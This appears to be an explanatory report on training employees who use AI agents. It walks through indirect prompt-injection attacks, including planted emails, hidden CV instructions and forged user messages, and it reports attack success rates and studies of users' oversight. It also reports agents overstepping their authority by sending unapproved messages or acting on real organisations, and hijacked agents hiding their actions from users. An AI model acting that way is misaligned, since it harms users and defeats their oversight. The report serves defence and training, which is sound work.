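# Security awareness training for employees who use AI agents

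## How outside content can take over an AI agent

Security awareness training teaches employees who are not security specialists to recognise and report attacks on their organisation. Most of it deals with phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away a password, opening a malicious file or paying a false invoice. Employees who use AI agents face a related attack in which the message tricks the agent instead, and the employee may never read it.

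An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, a browser or files. Like a chatbot, it runs on a large language model. A chatbot returns text, and nothing happens until a person acts on it, but an agent's output also includes tool calls, which are actions through connected software, such as opening a file or sending a message. If an employee asks for help chasing late suppliers, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent searches the mailbox, works out who has not replied and writes to them from the employee's address.

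To do its work, an AI agent has to read a lot of material that nobody in the organisation wrote or checked, such as incoming email, web pages, CVs and shared files. Anyone who can add to this untrusted content can try to steer the agent. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The kind that concerns office staff is indirect prompt injection, where the text sits in content the agent reads. A successful injection hijacks the agent, which then pursues the attacker's aim instead of the user's, or alongside it.

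### One hijack, step by step

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which the attack consists of a single email. An employee asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in, and the agent uses a tool call to fetch the recent messages. One is a warning about a contract deadline with money at stake. Another looks like marketing but contains instructions for the agent to mark the deadline warning as read and leave it out of the summary.

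The planted text has no effect until the model processes the employee's request and the fetched messages together and treats the planted lines as part of the task. The agent then makes another tool call to mark the warning as read, which it has permission to do, and summarizes the remaining mail. The employee sees nothing urgent in the summary and misses the deadline.

The attacker only had to send an email, without stealing a password or installing anything, because the agent already had the employee's access. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer rights induces to misuse its access. The potential damage depends on what the agent can reach. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites a demonstration in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate their target, extract data and turn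 on a boiler.

### Why models do not keep instructions and data apart

A language model receives everything as one continuous run of text, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web page it has just fetched, and its own earlier reasoning. Developers insert labels to mark the source of each part, and they train the model to give a user's words more authority than a web page's.

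Ye and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity reflects those labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label a passage carried. They then ran an ordinary conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and applied the classifier to the model's reasoning. The classifier gave this text an 85% chance of being the model's own reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. The result depended on how the text sounded, and the labels made almost no difference.

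Attackers control how their text sounds, and this can affect whether an attack succeeds. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out confidential data, the success rate rose from 2% when the model was least confused about the source of the text to 70% when it was most confused. In a separate experiment, planted text that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. Rewording the text to keep the argument but remove the imitation reduced the success rate to 10%.

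The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber security, had published a similar diagnosis in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares the problem with an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Developers can prevent the older attack by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model can't enforce this separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The paper gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

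David C accepts that training and better marking of outside text make prompt injection less likely to succeed. But language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and other text, so David C argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way the database attack can be. David C calls the models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises builders to limit what a confused agent can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C adds, a language model may be the wrong tool. OpenAI made much the same admission that month, according to The Decoder.

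*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) argues that even a clean separation between instructions and data would leave a major vulnerability. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and mention that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval happened, which the email cannot establish. An agent that ignored every such statement would be safe from this trick but of little use, since many of the statements are true.

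The framework comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what authority it is sent. An attacker can falsify any of these. For the impossibility argument, suppose two situations look identical to the agent after every available check, but the approval is genuine in one and forged in the other. The agent must then act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It carries out the fraud with probability *p* and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so the two failure rates add up to one. If *p* is 0.1, the agent stops nine frauds in ten but also blocks nine honest requests in ten.

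The proof concerns pairs of cases that the agent cannot tell apart using every check available. It does not establish that such pairs exist in any given workplace, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, and better checks make them rarer. For example, the agent can confirm a sender by cryptographic signature, confirm an approval in company records, or ask the user. The "always" in the title therefore fits an agent working entirely alone better than one working with an employee who knows what he or she approved.

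One set of experiments targeted an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Ordinary deceptive emails got the assistant to send a message in under 1% of cases. An attacking model was then allowed up to 15 tries per run, revising its email after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, most often by forging an earlier message from the user. The attacking model had read the assistant's standing instructions, which few outsiders could do. Its first email worked 61.4% of the time, and the best of its emails, unchanged, fooled GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

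Filters did not help much with this style of attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed an authority the user had never granted. The detectors distinguished these from the rest about as well as chance. A filter that catches crude attacks may miss one written as a polite, plausible business email.

### How often attacks succeed

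The missed-deadline scenario comes from a public competition whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several big AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents handled business tools such as email and shop systems, some wrote code, and others operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. An attack generally counted as a success only if it made the agent do the harmful thing and leave it out of its final message to the user. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

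Every model was vulnerable to some of the attacks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attackers succeeding in 0.5% of attempts. The rate was 1.0% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst. General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attack, since Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score about the same on a hard science test. Attacks succeeded more often against agents with business tools, the sort most office staff would use (4.8%), than against screen-operating agents (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%).

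These figures understate how often agents misbehaved, because an attack counted only if the agent's final message also concealed it. A separate AI model scored each message on whether it gave the attack away and, in some scenarios, on whether it misled the user about what the agent had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and its message met the concealment standard in about half of those. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its message met the standard just under a quarter of the time. Messages that fell short often gave an alert reader a chance to spot the attack, though people seldom do. The agent's log of tool calls would usually reveal more, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for users to check in practice.

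Dziemian and colleagues present these rates as an upper limit on how often a single attempt succeeds. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their additional filters. A real attacker has less information. But a busy agent may read thousands of outside items a day, and attacks that work on one model often work on others. The 44 that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

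All these models now have successors. Developers publish test results for each new model in a document called a system card. VentureBeat and The Decoder have reported the following figures from Anthropic's 2026 cards.

| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
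| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 0% across 129 scenarios | The Decoder |

The same model can appear invulnerable or highly vulnerable depending on the setting and how many attempts the attacker gets. In the screen-operating tests, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 99% within 30, so the results suggest that some situations resist attack however long the attacker persists, while others give way almost at once. Anyone who hears a single percentage from a vendor should ask which setting it describes and how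 many attempts it allows. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the true attack success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%.

Models released in the autumn continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress with Claude Haiku 5.5. Progress in small models may matter more to many employers than the flagship's record, because small models do the quick, repetitive work, and the smallest Claude model was the easiest of the three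 to hijack in the competition. An organisation's exposure depends on the model its staff use, which may not be the newest or the strongest.

### How common planted instructions are

The best measurement so far of how often an agent will run into an attack covers the public web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

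The sites' own operators wrote most of these injections, and many were defensive. Owners who dislike automated visitors plant text that tells an AI system to produce gibberish, leave personal data alone or reveal that it is a machine. Results from two other search services brought the collection to 15,387 injections. About 1,500 of those tried to promote a product, a source or a person, and 48 of them promoted a job candidate, so injections like the doctored CV in the NCSC's example do occur in practice. Only 13 injections tried to extract data.

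About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, and page authors disguised many of the others with tiny or background-coloured text. An employee who opens the page to check it will usually see nothing odd. Khodayari and colleagues tested such pages on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

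These figures are only partly reassuring for office work. A search for known phrases will miss emails like those Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian studied, which contain no telltale phrase. Khodayari and colleagues also looked only at what public servers send out, and a criminal who wants one company's payroll data has little reason to post instructions on the open web when he can write to the company. Much less is known about how often planted instructions arrive in corporate inboxes and shared folders.

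### Hijacks, mistakes and agents that overstep

Suppose an employee finds that an agent has emailed a draft contract to someone outside the company. If planted text in a message directed it to do so, the agent was hijacked. But it may have made an ordinary mistake, such as confusing two people with similar names. Or it may have summarised the draft as asked and then sent it to the other party as a next step nobody requested, exceeding its task with no attacker involved.

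AI agents overstep their authority often enough in tests that training should cover the problem separately. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian set up 100 office scenarios in which a colleague's email asked the agent to do an internal job that its user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and to send a message to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. An easy precaution is to state in the user's instructions that external communication needs the user's sign-off. In the tests, this eliminated the violations for every model except GPT-5.2, which still sent the message in 12 scenarios.

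Another 300 scenarios tested agents that had been told to handle one kind of request from a particular person, who then asked for something else. With no earlier exchanges, the models carried out the out-of-scope request in 30% to 36% of cases. After a series of legitimate requests had shown them what the delegation covered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7% of cases and the other two models in about 24%. A newly set up agent may therefore need closer monitoring than one that has already handled a series of legitimate requests.

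Agents can also overstep with more serious consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards were off, conditions far from those of an ordinary office. Newer models appear to be better behaved. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take hard-to-reverse actions or overstep its boundaries.

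The distinction matters because each cause calls for a different response. If the agent made a mistake, somebody has to repair the result. If it overstepped, it needs clearer instructions or less access. If it was hijacked, the planted text is still in the mailbox or shared folder, where the next agent to read it may follow it too, and an outsider may already have the data. The employee with the stray contract cannot tell which of these happened from the sent message, because it looks the same in every case. A specialist should work out the cause from the agent's log and the material it read beforehand.

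## What users notice when an agent has been hijacked

The employee who gave an agent its task is usually the first to suspect a problem, and nobody will examine the agent's log until someone does. The noticing rate is the share of people exposed to a hijack who sense that something is wrong, whether or not they can say what. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues reported the first large experiment on the subject, with 303 participants, and found a very low noticing rate.

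### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues built a test platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), with a working webmail inbox, PDF CVs and other realistic materials. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each a role and a goal, such as choosing the best candidate for a job. Participants worked towards it with an agent, without knowing that the study was about security. Each did three of nine tasks, and a session took about 40 minutes.

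Li and colleagues deliberately compromised every agent in the experiment. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 98.9% of the attacks succeeded when the researchers tested them on that model beforehand. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a compromised agent, but it doesn't measure how often attackers hijack current ones.

Most of the attacks used planted text. Invisible text in a CV inflated a candidate's qualifications, and a doctored depression questionnaire led the agent to report a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely ill. In the email task, a message instructed the agent to collect personal details from other emails, send them to the attacker, and then delete both the message and its own reply. One of the nine tasks involved no attacker. A secretarial agent booked a medical appointment and then a flight, and copied a note about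 recent heart surgery into the flight booking. The results count this ordinary mistake with the attacks.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The mildest was a single notice at the start, like a cookie banner. The next was a small icon and reminder beside each of the agent's answers. The strongest was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. Li and colleagues later asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. To count as identifying the attack, a participant also had to describe how it worked.

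With the one-time notice, 8.6% of users noticed something wrong, and only 2.7% identified the attack. Noticing rose to 20% with the constant reminder and 25% with the interrupting alert. Identification seems to have reached 17.2% with the alert, although the paper's labels for this figure are inconsistent.

Even the best of these results is poor. Participants still noticed nothing three times out of four, although the alert was supposed to appear exactly when something was wrong. An employer who wanted to use such an alert would also need software that recognises suspicious output, and the two detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested on plausible business emails did about as well as chance.

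### What the percentages count

The 8.6% is a share of completed tasks, not of people. Li and colleagues give the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, and only the second set fits their other figures. If 183 people did three tasks each, 8.6% is 47 of 549 tasks. The same arithmetic gives 36 of 180 tasks for the reminder and 45 of 180 for the alert. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one of the three attacks they faced.

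Li and colleagues say they assigned the warnings at random and got balanced groups, but random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. If something else determined who saw which warning, the groups may have differed in other ways, and the gain from 8.6% to 25% may not be entirely due to the alert.

Some features of the study probably raised the noticing rate. It counted "unsure" answers as noticing, and it asked people directly whether anything had seemed odd, which no one does in an ordinary working day. The sample questionnaire also ends by describing the manipulation, which gave a strong hint to anyone who answered it for one task before considering the next. Other features may have lowered the rate. Participants had nothing at stake, and an employee who knows the candidates, the suppliers and the usual prices might catch things that a stranger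 would miss. The 8.6% figure is better treated as a sign that most people miss most hijacks than as a rate to expect in any particular office.

The participants were not novices. Half used AI systems every day, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs.

### Why alerts helped with some tasks and not others

The interrupting alert made a large difference in some tasks and hardly any in others. Li and colleagues single out four.

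| Task | What the agent did | Noticed, one-time notice | Noticed, interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | Switched off its search tool and made up citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing cover letters | Spelled "University" as "Universität" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Planning a trip | Added $10 to one company's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | Sent out personal details and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

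Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how much effort it takes to check. An odd spelling is visible on the page, and a user can test a citation by looking it up. An inflated fare looks like any other fare until someone prices the ride elsewhere. In the email task, the agent had deleted both incriminating messages, so a participant who went back to the inbox had little to find. The researchers argue that people guess when an alert interrupts them but leaves them with a difficult check.

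The explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results and did not test it by making one task easier or harder to check. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 50% means roughly ten people and 15% means three. The gap between web search and email is probably real, but the rise from 9.3% to 15% in the email task could easily be chance. There is therefore no good evidence that the alert helped with the kind of work many office staff would give an agent.

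### Why people missed the attacks

Li and colleagues sort participants' comments and behaviour into six patterns of thinking. "Task-focused tunneling" means being too absorbed in the job to notice anything else. Only 24% of those who got the one-time notice confirmed seeing it, and one IT professional missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". In "partial verification", people check the first few results and, if these are right, accept the rest. "Vigilance degradation" is similar but develops more slowly, as a run of good results makes checking seem unnecessary. A teacher who used to think AI output needed double or triple checking decided this agent was "just fine".

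Another pattern is "utility override," in which people accept a known risk because the agent saves them so much effort. In "algorithmic adherence," they assume that an agent that performs well must be safe, although a hijacked agent can do its assigned task well while also working for the attacker. In "transparency preference," they trust a system more because it displays warnings.

Many people who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack said afterwards that they trusted AI more than before. One said that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warnings as proof that something was protecting them. In the alert group, people who missed the attack also found the experience more pleasant than people who noticed it (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). The alert had failed to help the people who enjoyed it most, although Li and colleagues take the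 high ratings as a sign that users welcome interruptions.

Trainers may find the six patterns useful as descriptions that staff will recognise, but they are weaker as explanations because Li and colleagues do not report how many people showed each one. They also propose that the patterns form a downward spiral, in which users are delighted by the agent's usefulness, then check less carefully, and finally surrender their judgement. But their quotations come from different people, and a 40-minute session is too short to show anyone going through all the stages.

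They also conclude that people know when a task is risky but act no more safely. Participants rated the attack on the medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But the sample questionnaire describes the attack before asking how severe it is. If the medical questionnaire did the same, participants gave their rating after being told about the attack, and they may not have sensed any danger while working.

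### Confidence, expertise and suspicion

Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said that they often or always double-checked AI output, and 75.3% were confident that they could spot problems in it. Neither answer predicted whether they would notice an attack. The more confident participants noticed 8.0% of attacks and the less confident 8.9%, and the rates for frequent and infrequent checkers were almost identical. An employer who surveys staff on how well prepared they feel will learn little about whether they would notice a hijack.

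The evidence on trust is mixed. In one analysis, people who started with high trust in AI noticed attacks as often as everyone else. In another, those who noticed at least one attack had started with slightly lower trust (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), and more of them had experienced or heard of problems with AI. The statistics for this second analysis differ between the paper's text and its table. For how often people said they checked, the p-value is 0.045 in one and 0.054 in the other, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The differences between the groups may be real, but the evidence is too weak to base a training programme on.

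The gaps were much larger when participants were grouped by the answers they gave after the tasks. Those who found the agent's output inconsistent with what they expected noticed 24.3% of attacks, against 6.9% for the rest. Those who said they had relied on their own judgement noticed 19.6%, which implies about 11% for everyone else. Li and colleagues interpret this as a "security mindset" of healthy scepticism. However, these answers may be as much a result of noticing attacks as a cause, because someone who has just spotted a fault will naturally say that the output was inconsistent and that they used their own judgement.

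Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants under every kind of warning. With the one-time notice, they detected 6.8% of attacks, compared with 9.6% for the others. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of them noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's output but trust the process behind it.

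Li and colleagues do not report a significance test for the overall gap, which is probably not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for the professionals and 33 of 342 for the others, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in four. The two groups also did different tasks, because the medical and programming tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds. The paradox is therefore unproven, but technical staff showed no sign of doing better than their colleagues, so these results give no reason to excuse them from training.

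### What people learn from an attack

Li and colleagues told participants about the attacks afterwards. Over 90% of those who had noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers conclude that direct experience teaches better than abstract warnings, and propose HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" in which employees can fail safely.

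The experiment did not test this idea, though it is reasonable. The 90% figure covers only people who had noticed the hijacking, who presumably needed the lesson least, and it records only their intentions at the end of the session. Nobody took a training course, no control group learned the same facts from a page of text, and nobody was retested a month later with another compromised agent. Phishing trials, which measure what employees do after training, are a better guide to whether such intentions last.

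People may learn nothing from an attack they don't notice. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), Chen, Ma and colleagues had 39 people do six web tasks each, such as looking up a flight booking, under an invented identity. Every page contained a trap. Some asked for irrelevant private data such as a credit score, some preselected a paid membership, and some hid malicious instructions in a privacy policy. Before and after each task, participants rated their willingness to hand it to an AI agent, and the ratings did not change significantly for any of the six kinds of trap.

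The participants in this study did the tasks themselves and never saw an agent get hijacked, so the result does not show that people keep trusting an agent after seeing it fail. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may not have realised that the pages contained attacks, and so had no reason to change their minds. The sample of 39 could also have been too small to detect a slight change.

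In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, 38 of 39 human participants accepted a privacy policy that had instructions for agents buried in it. Five of the six agents tested obeyed those instructions between 41% and 74% of the time. Few people read privacy policies in ordinary life, but an agent takes in the small print that its user would skip. A user who had scrolled past the policy would not know why the agent had suddenly opened another site and entered personal data there. The study's other figures for human participants are less reliable, since the share who left a paid membership switched on is 76.9% in the results table and 35.9% in the text.

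### Watching an agent at work

HAT-Lab participants mostly judged the results an agent gave them. Following the agent's steps is safer in one respect, as it can help people avoid manipulative website designs. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a browser. The sites contained such designs, including pre-ticked consent boxes. Participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. They avoided pre-ticked boxes 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when supervising.

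Most of the improvement came from caution. Supervisors often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. But they were less aware of the manipulation than people working alone, because their attention followed the agent's path across the page. The study suggests that people can prevent some harm by stopping an agent that surprises them, even before they know what is wrong. However, stopping a recording has no consequences, and manipulative web design is a milder threat than a hijack.

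Reading the agent's own account of its steps is less effective. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 employees of a large technology firm an agent that lists each action and summarises groups of actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained two.

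Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These errors were all accidental, and an attacker who wanted to mislead the user would presumably make the agent's account more convincing. Few people read such records in full. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports, from interviews with 17 developers, that oversight in practice meant spot checks and rules of thumb.

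### How people answer approval prompts

Many agents ask the user to confirm a consequential action before they carry it out. This request, called an approval prompt, gives the employee a chance to stop a hijack before it does any harm, but only if the employee reads it.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness,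 since most requests from a working agent deserve approval, but it does mean that users get very little practice in refusing.

Surveys like this one record only how careful people think they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people programming with an agent, distinguishes between that belief, what people visibly do to check the work, and whether they catch the fault. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to measuring whether people catch faults.

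*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has the participants most like ordinary office staff. Ting Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven. Thirty of them approved the least alarming one, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and without it the rate drops to 32%. But 12 let the agent read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

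Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent then asked about an action outside its task, they approved it 67% of the time. Fifty-six of these requests were for actions that the participant had said before the exercise the agent should never take, and participants still approved 24 of them. Yan cannot say why this group approved more. Yan also recruited some of its members later, without random assignment. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, including the one that protected them least.

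Yan's simulation involved no attacker, and some of the extra actions looked helpful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested permission prompts from hijacked agents. In its main example, the user wants supplier invoices reconciled and allows the agent to send only the totals to the outside auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so even a careful reader cannot tell from the prompt that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

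Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
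| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Stating the consequence plainly ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") seems to have helped further, but with only 20 people in each group, Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that it made no difference. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the ordinary one and led people to refuse slightly more legitimate requests.

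The volunteers knew that their job was to approve or refuse requests, and every other request was unsafe, so they were probably more alert than an employee who has approved the last fifty prompts without incident. Training can teach that employee to read more carefully, but if the prompt doesn't show what the file contains, only a change to the software can add that information.

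## What to ask of staff and what to leave to technical controls

Employees miss most hijacks and approve many requests they should refuse, so an organisation should rely on them only where software cannot do the job. Employees know what they asked the agent to do, which tasks are sensitive and what a normal result looks like. But they can't see hidden text, and few will stay alert through fifty approval prompts. The organisation has to decide what the agent can access and what it may do without asking before anyone writes a training course.

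### Controls that work when nobody is paying attention

The basic control is least privilege, giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. If an agent that summarises project documents has no access to the payroll folder, planted text can't make it copy anyone's salary, even if the employee doesn't notice the text. The limit has to be set in the permissions of the account or the connected software. An instruction to stay out of the folder is much weaker, because a hijacked agent may ignore it.

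Permissions also tend to be too broad from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint guide by six national cyber security agencies published in May 2026, gives the example of a procurement agent. For convenience, its owners give it access to the finance system, email and contract files, and they review its permissions only when it goes into service. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action, so even an alert employee would have had very little to notice.

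Another control keeps agents that read untrusted content away from sensitive material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, explains this using what some specialists call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, collect confidential files and send them out. Removing any one of them prevents this. An email agent might process only messages from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved addresses.

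Splitting the work between agents can have the same effect. One agent reads incoming documents, and another, which never sees them, handles the confidential records. The agencies recommend separating roles this way and strictly controlling what passes between the agents, since planted text could otherwise reach the second agent in a summary from the first.

The trifecta rule addresses data theft but not other harms. The agent that hid a contract deadline from its user sent nothing to anyone. An agent with no outside connection can still give its user a false ranking or an incomplete summary.

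Some actions are hard to undo, such as paying an invoice, sending a message or permanently deleting a file. Software can block these actions or replace them with milder ones, such as saving a draft for a person to send. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a human to approve any high-impact action and to review requests to delete logs before they are carried out. Such protections can have gaps. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the company's agent for general office work asks before it permanently deletes a file, but this protection doesn't apply when the agent operates the computer's screen directly.

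The six agencies say that the people who design or operate the system should decide when the agent must ask for approval, and they explicitly rule out leaving that decision to the agent. An attacker who controls an agent would want it to conclude that no approval is needed. Google's browser agent follows this rule in part. 9to5Google reports that the agent checks for sensitive sites against a fixed list, so planted text cannot stop it from asking. For payments and messages, the agent "will try to" pause, which is a weaker guarantee.

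Other products leave more to judgement. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change or send something need human approval by default, but the agent's builder can change this. Anthropic's Cowork has an automatic mode in which Claude reviews its own actions and blocks those it considers unsafe. This fits poorly with the agencies' rule, because a model decides when to involve the user. Still, there is a case for automatic review, because people who get a prompt for everything approve nearly everything. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals which users click through may create only an "illusion of oversight". A sensible compromise is to set a rule that a few actions always need human approval, and leave the rest to automatic checks.

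An organisation that does not want to make all these choices one by one can sometimes get them as a package. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that limits or switches off live web access, agent mode, live connections to other software and file downloads, among other features. Its protection does not depend on how alert the employee is. It also removes much of what makes an agent useful, as every control in this group does to a lesser degree. Most organisations will accept some risk to keep the tool useful, and training has to deal with that risk.

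### What the agencies' guide offers on training

The six agencies' guide offers little help with training. It has about 28 pages and makes dozens of recommendations on identity checks, monitoring, testing and isolation, but its only advice on training staff is one line in a list about governance: "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy". It does not describe what an ordinary user should learn, how long the training should take or how to tell whether it worked.

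This is a matter of audience more than neglect. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) labels the guide as written for government, infrastructure and large organisations, and most of the text addresses the people who build, sell or run agents. A trainer can still use the agencies' advice to give agents only low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, that advice would rule out most work with inboxes, job applications and payments, which many employers already use agents for. An employer that departs from the advice should say so and tell staff which tasks it allows, so that employees don't each have to decide for themselves.

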